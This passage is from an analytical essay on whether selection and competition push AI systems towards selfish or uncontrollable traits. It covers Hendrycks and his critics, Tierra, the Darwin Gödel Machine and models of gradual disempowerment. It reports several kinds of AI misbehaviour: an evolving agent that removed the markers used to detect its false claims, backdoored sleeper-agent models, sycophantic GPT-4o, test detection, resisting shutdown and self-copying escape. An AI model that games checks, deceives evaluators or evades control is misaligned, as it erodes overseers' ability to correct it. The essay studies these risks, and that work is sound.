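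Developers would fail to keep rule-breaking down if they adjusted the agents only once. The two types would then break rules in 5% and 25% of their jobs, selection would keep favouring the careless ones, and the average would climb towards 25%, above its starting level. The adjustment also has to reach the agents that are spreading. If the careless agents hid their rule-breaking and developers adjusted only the careful ones, the copying term would shrink to 50/125 × −5 = −2 points, which would only cancel the effect of selection.

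The Price equation is always true because it only divides a change into two parts. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict anything until somebody measures or estimates those parts. Biologists get a prediction from it by adding an assumption. If copies are exact and z is fitness itself, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. This result is a version of the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, average fitness rises by 0.0625/1.25 = 0.05, from 1.25 to 1.30.

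Harris shows that the theorem fails once copies can differ greatly from their originals. Even in biology, a type with moderate fitness can displace a fitter one if mutations usually ruin the fitter type's offspring but do little harm to its own. AIs that design their successors might change far more in one step than any organism does. Harris models them as moving along the branches of an endless tree of possible programs, with no way back. In this model, average fitness can fall to zero, because nothing prevents an AI from designing a worse successor. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants stay just like it.

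Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of selection and redesign. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. If learning works well enough, a population adapts faster when its members pass on what they learn, and faster still when they also generate and test several variants of themselves. But if the tests measure the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Selection on real results might correct the mistake, but perhaps slowly.

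### Parasites and defences in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a computer world called Tierra in which copying errors were random and nobody chose which programs survived. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and placed one copy in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program a little processing time in turn. When the memory was about 80% full, it began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also introduced an error about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

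One possible error turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra could run their neighbours' instructions, so the offspring reproduced as parasites, using the copying routines of nearby programs. When small size was an advantage, the parasites outcompeted their hosts until hosts were scarce. Most parasites then had no host within reach and died, and the hosts recovered.

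Other programs then evolved defences against the parasites. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted them, but a parasite of 51 instructions got round the resistance. Others captured the processing time of any parasite that borrowed their copying routine and used that time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later programs shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to help them reproduce. Cheats of only 27 instructions then settled between these neighbours and exploited their cooperation.

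Ray designed none of these traits, and none of the programs could model its surroundings or plan. Adaptation therefore does not need an intelligent designer for each trait. Cooperation also evolved, although cheats evolved after it, so the results do not show that selection always favours exploitation. The parasites also kept the community more varied. Ray started one run with 20 sizes of program and no parasites, and eight sizes remained at the end. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 remained, including the parasite.

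Tierra still depended heavily on its designer. Ray wrote the ancestor by hand and invented a language of 32 instructions in which random changes often left a working program. He explained that in ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. He also ran everything inside a simulated computer, partly to keep the programs from evolving into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Two communities died out after their programs grew so long that they probably could no longer copy themselves accurately. A third died when the mutation rate was set too high. According to an encyclopedic summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, Tierra eventually stops producing anything new, as other digital worlds do.

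### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI development could become more like Tierra, as people have less and less say in which systems spread. His first premise is that competition drives AI development. Companies and armies adopt whatever gives them an advantage, and human oversight takes time and money. After a system has worked for months without needing correction, its owners stop checking it. A company or army that refuses to hand decisions over to AI loses to rivals that hand them over.

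Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could read its strategy from its code. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not planned or predicted. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This shows that they will give up one safety property under competition, but not that they will accept systems that harm their customers, since opaque systems can still behave well.

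The second premise is that selection favours selfish traits. An agent is selfish, whatever its motives, if its behaviour tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. It is altruistic if it helps others spread at a cost to itself. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish without intending anything. It makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. He also calls AIs selfish if they help other AIs but not people.

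He gives several reasons why such traits would spread. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, because tests might not catch it. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed emissions tests using software that detected the test and changed how the engine ran.

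Hendrycks then considers what makes animals and people cooperate, and argues that most of these mechanisms would not protect people from AIs. Animals return favours, but advanced AIs may have little to gain from human favours. Groups whose members help one another can outcompete other groups, but a group made up only of AIs might do better than a mixed one. Animals also help their relatives, which biologists expect to evolve when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but his conclusion still holds because people and AIs are hardly related, so almost no benefit would be large enough.

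From these premises, he concludes that the AIs that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, and that they could displace people as an invasive species displaces native ones. If "selfish" means only "good at spreading", the first claim is nearly true by definition, and it applies even to an assistant that spreads because its answers are honest and helpful. The conclusion is alarming only if "selfish" means spreading at people's expense. Supporting that conclusion requires showing that harming people gives an AI an advantage that usefulness does not.

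Hendrycks proposes several countermeasures and says that each has holes, so people should combine them:

- Developers could train AIs on a mixture of human values. In a simulated "moral parliament", delegates for different ethical theories would negotiate over what the AI should do.
- An AI could have an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks unacceptable actions, and other programs could inspect its inner workings for signs of deception.
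- AIs with different goals could join forces against any that tried to seize power. Hendrycks calls this group a Leviathan and wants it to depend on people, so that its members do not conspire against them.
- Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation and agree among themselves to reduce the pressure to compete.

He also advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread.

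In the equations, training, consciences and inspection mainly affect the copying term, because they change what the next version is like. Regulation and treaties affect selection by reducing a harmful variant's advantage. If they cut that advantage from 50% to 5%, the variant would still take over, but in 188 generations instead of 23. To stop it, they would have to remove or reverse the advantage, or developers would have to keep correcting the copies faster than selection spread the variant.

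### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked to see a formal model behind such an extreme conclusion. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, he wrote, but Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments with some odd examples.

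Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. First, people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Few people want ruthless assistants, so selection might favour pleasant ones. Boudry makes a similar point when he compares AI to domesticated animals. Second, people can use the kind of contract that economists study between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. The contract gives the agent a reason to work by tying its reward to the results. An agent that does not mind risk can bear all the gains and losses, so its interest matches the principal's, but one that dislikes risk will do somewhat less than the principal would like. If AIs did no work, people would stop investing in them, and they would stop spreading.

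The assumption about contracts holds only if the AI wants something that people can withhold. A company can refuse to pay a lazy contractor, but it has less leverage over an AI that wants nothing, or one that can take the money without doing the work. An AI can also please people without benefiting them. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely seeming useful among the traits that could help an AI spread, but does not calculate which would matter more.

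Harris's model, published three years after Hendrycks's paper, comes close to what Cowen asked for. In it, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. Harris finds that if deceiving the human judges adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, evolution will select for both ability and deception. Suppose people give computing power in proportion to a score, and an honest AI scores 10 for real ability. A second AI has a real ability of 9 but gains 3 points by deception, so it scores 12. Its relative fitness is 1.2, so it would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 50 generations. The average score would rise while the average ability fell. An AI with an ability of 10 and the same skill at deception would then displace it.

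People can choose which AIs to copy and still not get what they want. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AIs and assumes that they do not adapt to one another or to people's behaviour, so it cannot establish how a real market would develop.

### What needs evidence

The equations support one part of Hendrycks's argument well. If a harmful trait is heritable and gives AIs a steady advantage, even a small one, it will spread through a large population unless something counteracts it. Hendrycks writes that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, which leaves the question of how strong it is, and his conclusion depends largely on the answer. The equations cannot show that harmful AIs leave more copies, or that selection will outpace the developers who redesign them, because both depend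 on what happens in actual markets, armies and laboratories.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) recommends keeping reproductive histories, records of which variants contribute to later generations, as well as testing AIs one at a time. Researchers could use these records to check whether AIs with weaker constraints leave more descendants, which individual tests would not show.

One well-documented episode gives some support to both Hendrycks and Cowen. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in early trials seemed to like the new version. After the release, people complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Selection by user approval had favoured an appearance of helpfulness, as Hendrycks feared. But OpenAI reversed the change once people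 noticed the flattery, although a subtler form might have lasted longer.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures as one of seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. They warn that training agents to compete might favour aggression and dishonesty, as competition may have done in human evolution. Agents might also learn these traits from human writing without competing, and agents that keep adapting to one another might push each other to develop dangerous new abilities. Hammond and colleagues call for more research on these pressures, including simulations, and do not claim to have measured them in the market.

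Vallinder and Hughes simulated selection among AI agents in 2024. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, repeatedly chose how much of their money to give to another agent, who received twice the amount given. Each could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Keeping money helped an agent reach the richer half, but groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not learn to cooperate. Both faced the same selection rule, so the difference must have come from the models and the strategies they wrote. The agents were generous only to other AIs, however, which is compatible with Hendrycks's fear that AIs will cooperate with one another and leave people out.

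## Selection under human control and selection without it

The same equations describe selection whether or not people choose which variants to copy, but the traits that spread can be very different. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest animals of each generation to have cubs. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the cubs whined for attention and licked people as dogs do. His team bred a second line for aggression, and those foxes attacked anyone who came near the cage. If nobody chose the parents, foxes that ran up to people in a wood full of hunters would soon disappear.

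### Why control of reproduction matters

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this difference. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and breeds without them. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Present AI systems pass it easily, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

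Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, which apply to selective breeding by humans as well as to selection in the wild. He then concludes that AIs will become selfish, which is reasonable to expect only from selection in the wild. For centuries people have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them, and this has made many breeds meek. Developers who notice that a model deceives customers can select against it in a similar way.

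A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want, and that few breeders want an AI that seeks power for itself.

Competition might force breeders to accept dangerous traits they do not want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that helped bankrupt it. But a plane crash is obvious, and everyone knows whose plane it was. If an AI system slowly gave thousands of people bad advice, or harmed people who were not its customers, the company that made it might never lose money as a result. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder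 to regulate than aircraft, because it can fail in so many ways and engineers understand so little of how it works.

### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich compare breeding with evolution in the wild using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a population's position depends on where it falls on several scales. Clear cases of evolution by natural selection lie in one region, and doubtful cases lie further away. Most computer viruses are a doubtful case because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate. The table applies the most relevant scales to AI.

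| Scale | Clear Darwinian case | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Perfect for files, loose from one release to the next |
| What success depends on | Mostly the individual's own traits | Also the maker's budget and marketing |
| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Often a complete redesign |
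| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. The more foresight guides selection, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and the less reason there is to expect the selfish creatures that such evolution tends to produce.

The other rows are less reassuring. Bacteria often pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, which moves them away from the clear Darwinian case and makes them harder to kill. Stuff describes a similar possibility for AI, in which a language model identifies the functions it needs to survive and copies the code from elsewhere. Even the last row is reassuring only if the foresight serves people. Boudry and Friederich expect that very intelligent AIs outside human control would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. They are right that this would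 not be blind selection, but people would have no more control over it than over the evolution of bacteria.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. These categories are almost the same as domesticated and feral. Developers act as breeders when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them and keep the best. Ray's Tierra was an ecosystem scenario, though a confined one.

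The three authors see several ways for AI to pass from selection under human control to selection without it. Companies publish models and agent programs that anyone can copy and change, which spreads control among many people. Website operators and criminals then select for traits the original developer tried to remove. Researchers also let the software itself do more of the breeding. Finally, an AI might deceive people or break into computers to become able to copy itself, with changes that later copies inherit.

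Once this happened, evolution could be much faster than in animals. An agent can save what it has learned, and every copy can start with that knowledge, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at work. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such an AI would not need to be clever to manipulate people. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects, often making them bite, which spreads the virus.

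The paper concludes that people must keep AI reproduction under "absolute and complete" central control. No government could now achieve this for models that companies have published, because people all over the world have copies on private computers. Such control is more realistic for future models and for the large data centres that the most capable ones need.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The hardest system to classify is one that rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that breeds coding agents. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers replaced them with tests. The program starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

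1. It picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the program discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the agents improved the software around it, for example by giving themselves better editing tools and making several attempts at each task. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the agents had not used while evolving. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the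 best one 59.5%.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, so the agents in the full system had apparently become better at both fixing bugs and producing good offspring.

Boudry points out that people set the fitness criteria. The researchers chose the programming tasks and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. He therefore counts the system as domesticated, whereas Müller and his co-authors see it as gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess five properties, which help show where these views differ.

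| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself without people | Yes, but only when the main program picks it | Yes |
| Passes on changes | Yes, in the agent's code | Yes, in the program's code |
| Produces variation | Agents rewrite their code on purpose | Random copying errors |
| What selects | Scores on tasks that people chose | Competition for memory and processing time |
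| Access to the outside world | Very limited | None |

The only deep difference is in what does the selecting, and Boudry is right about that. But because the researchers no longer supplied the variation, they depended heavily on the test used to select agents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a test leaves out safety, the loop could make agents less safe with every generation. In a side experiment that showed how this might begin, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect false claims. The agent had not gone feral, since people still controlled every copy, but they were selecting for something they did not want.

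The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system would fit the ecosystem scenario if its agents could also change the test or get themselves copied without passing it.

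### Whether many breeders amount to none

Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder in charge. When anyone can copy and modify a model, they write, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replied in an essay that medieval wheat and dog breeds came from thousands of farmers and dog owners making their own choices, often without thinking about breeding, and with no central office planning the result. He adds that because people want different things from AI, their choices are less likely to push every system towards the same selfish type.

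This answer works for most traits, but it fails for the ability to copy oneself. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists each run an agent, and each agent begins to make unauthorised copies. 999 owners delete theirs and one lets it run. A sheep trait that 999 in 1,000 farmers disliked would stay rare, but the surviving agent can spread without any other owner's help. If its reproduction number is above 1, its descendants can soon outnumber all the agents the other owners kept. The average owner's taste therefore determines how docile most agents are, but whether any escape may depend on the most careless owner.

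The second argument is that selection continues after a model leaves the company that trained it. The company may choose a docile model, but a website may prefer a version that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal may prefer one that gets past filters. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He thinks the harm comes from human intentions, so calling the product selfish is misleading.

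Whether people control the selection affects the remedy, because a government can fine a tobacco company, but no one is in charge of an ecosystem. People who control selection can still produce harmful traits without intending to. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where owners changed a breed merely by keeping the animals they liked best. Similarly, a website that keeps whichever agent holds users' attention longest may end up with one that frightens or isolates them, although nobody at the company asked for that.

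### Selecting for ability

Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals fails because people select the two for different traits. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. Developers select AI for its ability to solve problems, and getting around a control is also a problem to solve. The more successful this selection is, the smaller the developers' advantage over the AI becomes.

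Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than the best humans but are no harder to control than before. This shows that greater ability does not always make a program try to escape. But a chess program has information only about the board, while a coding agent learns about the passwords, permissions and networks its operators use to confine it. That information would give it a means of escaping their control, though it might never use it that way.

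Belyaev's foxes suggest a solution that the paper's comparison leaves out, which is to breed for controllability directly. Developers can select for ability and obedience together, and Boudry cites evidence that successive models have scored better on tests of whether they behave as intended. But obedience is harder to measure in a model than in a fox. Belyaev's team could put a hand into the cage and watch how the fox reacted, and the fox did not know that its reaction affected its chance of being bred. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

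### Tests that see only behaviour

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour will miss rare disasters. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one job out of a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 jobs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give its copies 100 million jobs a day, the copies will cause about 100 disasters daily. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real jobs.

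Boudry grants that this is a risk but says breeders have always lived with it, since they knew nothing about genes until recently. In the 1960s, American plant breeders produced the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained dangerous amounts of a natural poison. They had tested the potato for frying but had not thought to test it for poison, and they withdrew it in 1970. The mistake did little harm because potatoes do not spread far by themselves and farmers could stop planting them. An AI company can withdraw a harmful model only while it still controls the copies.

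Unlike a potato, an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its motives only if it already had selfish ones, so this cannot explain how selfishness evolved. That is a sound objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it gives less reason to dismiss the danger itself, because a system could acquire such motives in other ways, for example if being switched off would stop it from finishing a task. Boudry and Friederich say that they have not ruled out disasters of this kind.

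### Whether apparent deception has evolved

Müller and his co-authors also wrote that existing models show "deceptive competence and persistence of hidden triggers" despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they gave no reference. A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues fits the description of hidden triggers. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The trigger had not evolved, because the researchers put it there deliberately, but the experiment supports the practical worry of Müller and his co-authors that developers may be unable to remove a trait they cannot see.

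Boudry says that deception would evolve only if deceptive agents left more copies than honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. He thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models caught deceiving people. He regards most apparent deception as imitation, in which a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story.

Boudry goes too far when he writes that nothing about a model's future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone. GPT-4o became flattering partly because it was trained on users' approval, and such training can also favor a model that misleads people into approving of it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version, as Boudry would expect, but this kind of selection removes only the deception that people notice.

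### When removal breeds resistance

This is one case of a general claim by Müller and his co-authors that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population selects for the ability to evade that control. Suppose a self-copying program has a million copies, and ten of them have a change that protects them from a security measure. The measure removes 99.9% of the others.

| | Unprotected copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
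|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After the first removal | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After regrowth to a million | 990,099 | 9,901 | 1% |
| After the second removal | 990 | 9,901 | 91% |

A resistant copy is 1,000 times as likely to survive a removal, so each removal multiplies the ratio of resistant to non-resistant copies by 1,000. The defenders would have little warning, because the first removal eliminates 99.9% of all copies and the second still eliminates 98.9%. If the population then grows back to a million, about 909,000 copies are resistant and a third removal eliminates only 9%.

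The calculation assumes that some copies are already resistant. If the defenders had acted when there were only 1,000 copies, with resistance at the same frequency of one in 100,000, there would have been a 99% chance that none was resistant. The measure would have left one copy on average, and none about 37% of the time. Repeating it before the survivors could multiply would almost certainly have eliminated the program. Repeating it quickly would not have worked on the million copies, because the ten resistant ones would have survived every time.

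The claim also fails for programs that never vary. Every copy of the Slammer worm was the same, so none could infect a patched computer. However many computers were patched, a worm that could infect them would have appeared only if a programmer had written it.

Control does not need to be perfect, even over living things. The smallpox vaccine did not protect everyone who received it, and many people were never vaccinated. Health workers still drove the virus's reproduction number below 1 everywhere, and it died out in 1977 without evolving a way round the vaccine. The paper's warning that only a completely effective measure avoids this trap is therefore too strong. An imperfect measure can succeed if it works before a resistant variant appears, or if resistance is very hard to evolve. The case for removing self-copying AI while it is still rare is much stronger than the case for giving up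 on imperfect control.

### How near the danger is

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which models have copied themselves, although in most of them researchers had told the models to do so. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes evolution possible. In their April article they had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has been domesticated for its entire history. Müller and colleagues answered that they had instead meant that people knew how such pandemics could start and could have regulated the causes more strictly.

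Treating an escape and its evolutionary consequences as separate events resolves part of the disagreement. The experiments suggest that an escape could happen fairly soon, but they provide little evidence about how long selfish traits would then take to evolve. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and would sooner lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its docility at first. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can also leave organisms badly suited to life in the wild, though many have established themselves there anyway.

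The docility would last longer if generations were longer. A less docile type with a 5% advantage would need centuries to take over among dogs, but only about six months among programs with one generation a day. Boudry expects that dangerous drives would take thousands or millions of generations to evolve, which is less reassuring for software than for animals because software generations can be much shorter.

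Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to ignore the harm that caution can do. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because it could cause blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots. He accepts that the rule may be different for catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

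They therefore disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Few people have a legitimate use for an AI that copies itself onto strangers' computers, so a ban on releasing one would do little harm. Absolute central control over all copying of AI would do far more, because it would also stop researchers and small companies from adapting published models. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so it supports the ban more clearly than central control.

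Rana and Singh want rules that regulators could apply before anyone settles the argument. The rules would require developers of powerful agents to record each version's ancestry, including its prompts, memory and tools, and to test whether the agent can be shut down. They would also forbid the release of an agent that could obtain cloud computers or install itself without supervision. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory and skills during a single long run. A regulator who examined only new releases would miss those changes.

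Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their rules are mostly prohibitions and set no numerical limits on variation or the rate of copying. A regulator could start by measuring an agent's reproduction number in a closed test network, though the result would be only as realistic as the network.

### People and AI as one unit

Both scenarios treat people and AI as separate populations. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the possibility that selection could come to act on the two together. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, are a precedent. They descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another microbe, and in time neither could reproduce without the other. Selection now acts on a cell and its mitochondria as one unit.

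*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how selection can act on a partnership. Researchers mixed equal numbers of red and green glowing bacteria in 60 small wells, so that each well looked yellow. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest wells, the mixture survived. Selection among wells had overcome selection among cells, but only because the researchers kept imposing it. Rainey calls such an outside structure a scaffold.

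For people and AI to become a unit in this sense, pairs of a person and an AI would have to differ in ways that affect how many children the person has. Children would have to inherit the contents of a parent's AI, as they inherit genes. Something would also have to keep the pairs together until they depended on each other. Rainey imagines a law that gives everyone an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. He thinks selection would then increase people's dependence on the AI until the law was no longer needed. A hammer could in principle form such a partnership with its owner, but he expects AI to do so much more easily because it learns from its user and responds at once.

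Rainey describes this transition as "imminently realizable", which is plausible only for the law. Selection would then have to work at the pace of human generations, so a type of human-AI pair with a 5% advantage would need about 5,000 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population. The AI is also unlikely to stay in the family for that long, because companies update millions of devices at once and each update can overwrite what a child inherited. As long as this continues, people and their AI do not form a unit of selection, however much they rely on each other. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, sets a similar test that requires human-AI systems to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation.

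Such a union might not be good for people, because selection would favour the pairs that left the most children, whether or not the people in them were happy or free. According to a press release about the work, distributed by idw, many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their ancestors' genes and cannot live alone. Rainey is most worried that a government or religious group might interfere with what passes from parent to child. Whoever controlled that inheritance would be selecting people as a breeder selects animals.

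## Whether competition determines who ends up in control

People who decide which AI systems to copy may still lose control over what those systems do, because they compete with one another. A company that lets its systems act without approval may beat one that checks every decision. If so, machines could end up in charge even though none of them sought power and nobody chose to give it to them. The argument has three steps:

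1. Companies, armies and governments that leave decisions to machines outperform those that leave them to people.
2. The cautious ones lose ground until they copy their rivals or disappear.
3. Machines then make most of the important decisions, and anyone who tries to take those decisions back falls behind again.

The competitors in this argument are organisations, so it could hold even if Hendrycks were wrong that selection favours selfish AIs.

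### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth $10 million a year. Each can have managers check what its AI system decides, or let the system act alone. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one lets its system act alone, that firm works faster and takes $8 million. Each firm's owners also value checking at $2 million a year, because an unchecked system might make a disastrous mistake. The table gives the total value to each firm in millions of dollars.

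| | B checks | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A 7, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |
| A delegates | A 8, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |

If B checks, A's owners get 7 by checking and 8 by delegating. If B delegates, they get 4 by checking and 5 by delegating. Whatever B does, A's owners do better by delegating, and the same is true for B's owners. Both firms therefore delegate and get 5 each, although each would have got 7 if both had checked. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

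The outcome depends on g, the income a firm gains by delegating ($3 million here), and c, the value its owners place on checking ($2 million). The owners delegate if g is greater than c, and they regret the joint result if c is greater than zero. If customers paid each firm an extra $2 million for a supervised service, c would in effect rise to $4 million, which exceeds g, and both firms would keep checking. If c were zero, the owners would not regret the result, though people outside the firms might.

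Firms that compete year after year can also use a threat to keep each other checking. Suppose two firms each promise to check as long as the other does, and to delegate for good once the other stops. A firm that breaks its promise gains $1 million that year and loses $2 million in every later year. If p is the chance that the market survives from one year to the next, the expected later loss is 2p/(1 − p) million dollars, which exceeds the gain if p is above one third. But the threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and a year of delegating doesn't produce a lasting lead. It also becomes less reliable as the number of firms grows. If each of 100 firms independently has a 95% chance of keeping such a promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.6%.

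### From Bostrom to gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people who live as software and can copy and edit their own minds. In one scenario, they hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is thriving but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that devote no resources to play, art or friendship outgrow the rest.

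Bostrom thought a group could not prevent this by abstaining, because the others would carry on without it. Somebody would have to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing minds that did nothing but work. This would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not, but that it could be good, bad or neutral.

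The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to ordinary machine learning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety, so an AI told to improve the figures might discourage people from reporting crimes. If the same thing happened throughout society, the figures would keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to steer society towards what they really wanted. Christiano thought that failure would probably not resemble the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

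Christiano also expected training, like economies and ecosystems, to produce some systems that tend to expand their own influence. These systems would behave well while doing so helped them, but might stop during a crisis, for example if many automated systems failed together. In the comments on the post, he explained that "influence" included control of the military, and that commanders might give an order that nobody carried out.

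Bostrom proposed coordination as a remedy, whereas Christiano described what would happen if people failed to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. His median forecast was that people would do this well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he told the podcast AXRP (2021), they would be unable to reverse the handover later because they would have no alternative to the machines, and the machines would be powerful enough to stop them.

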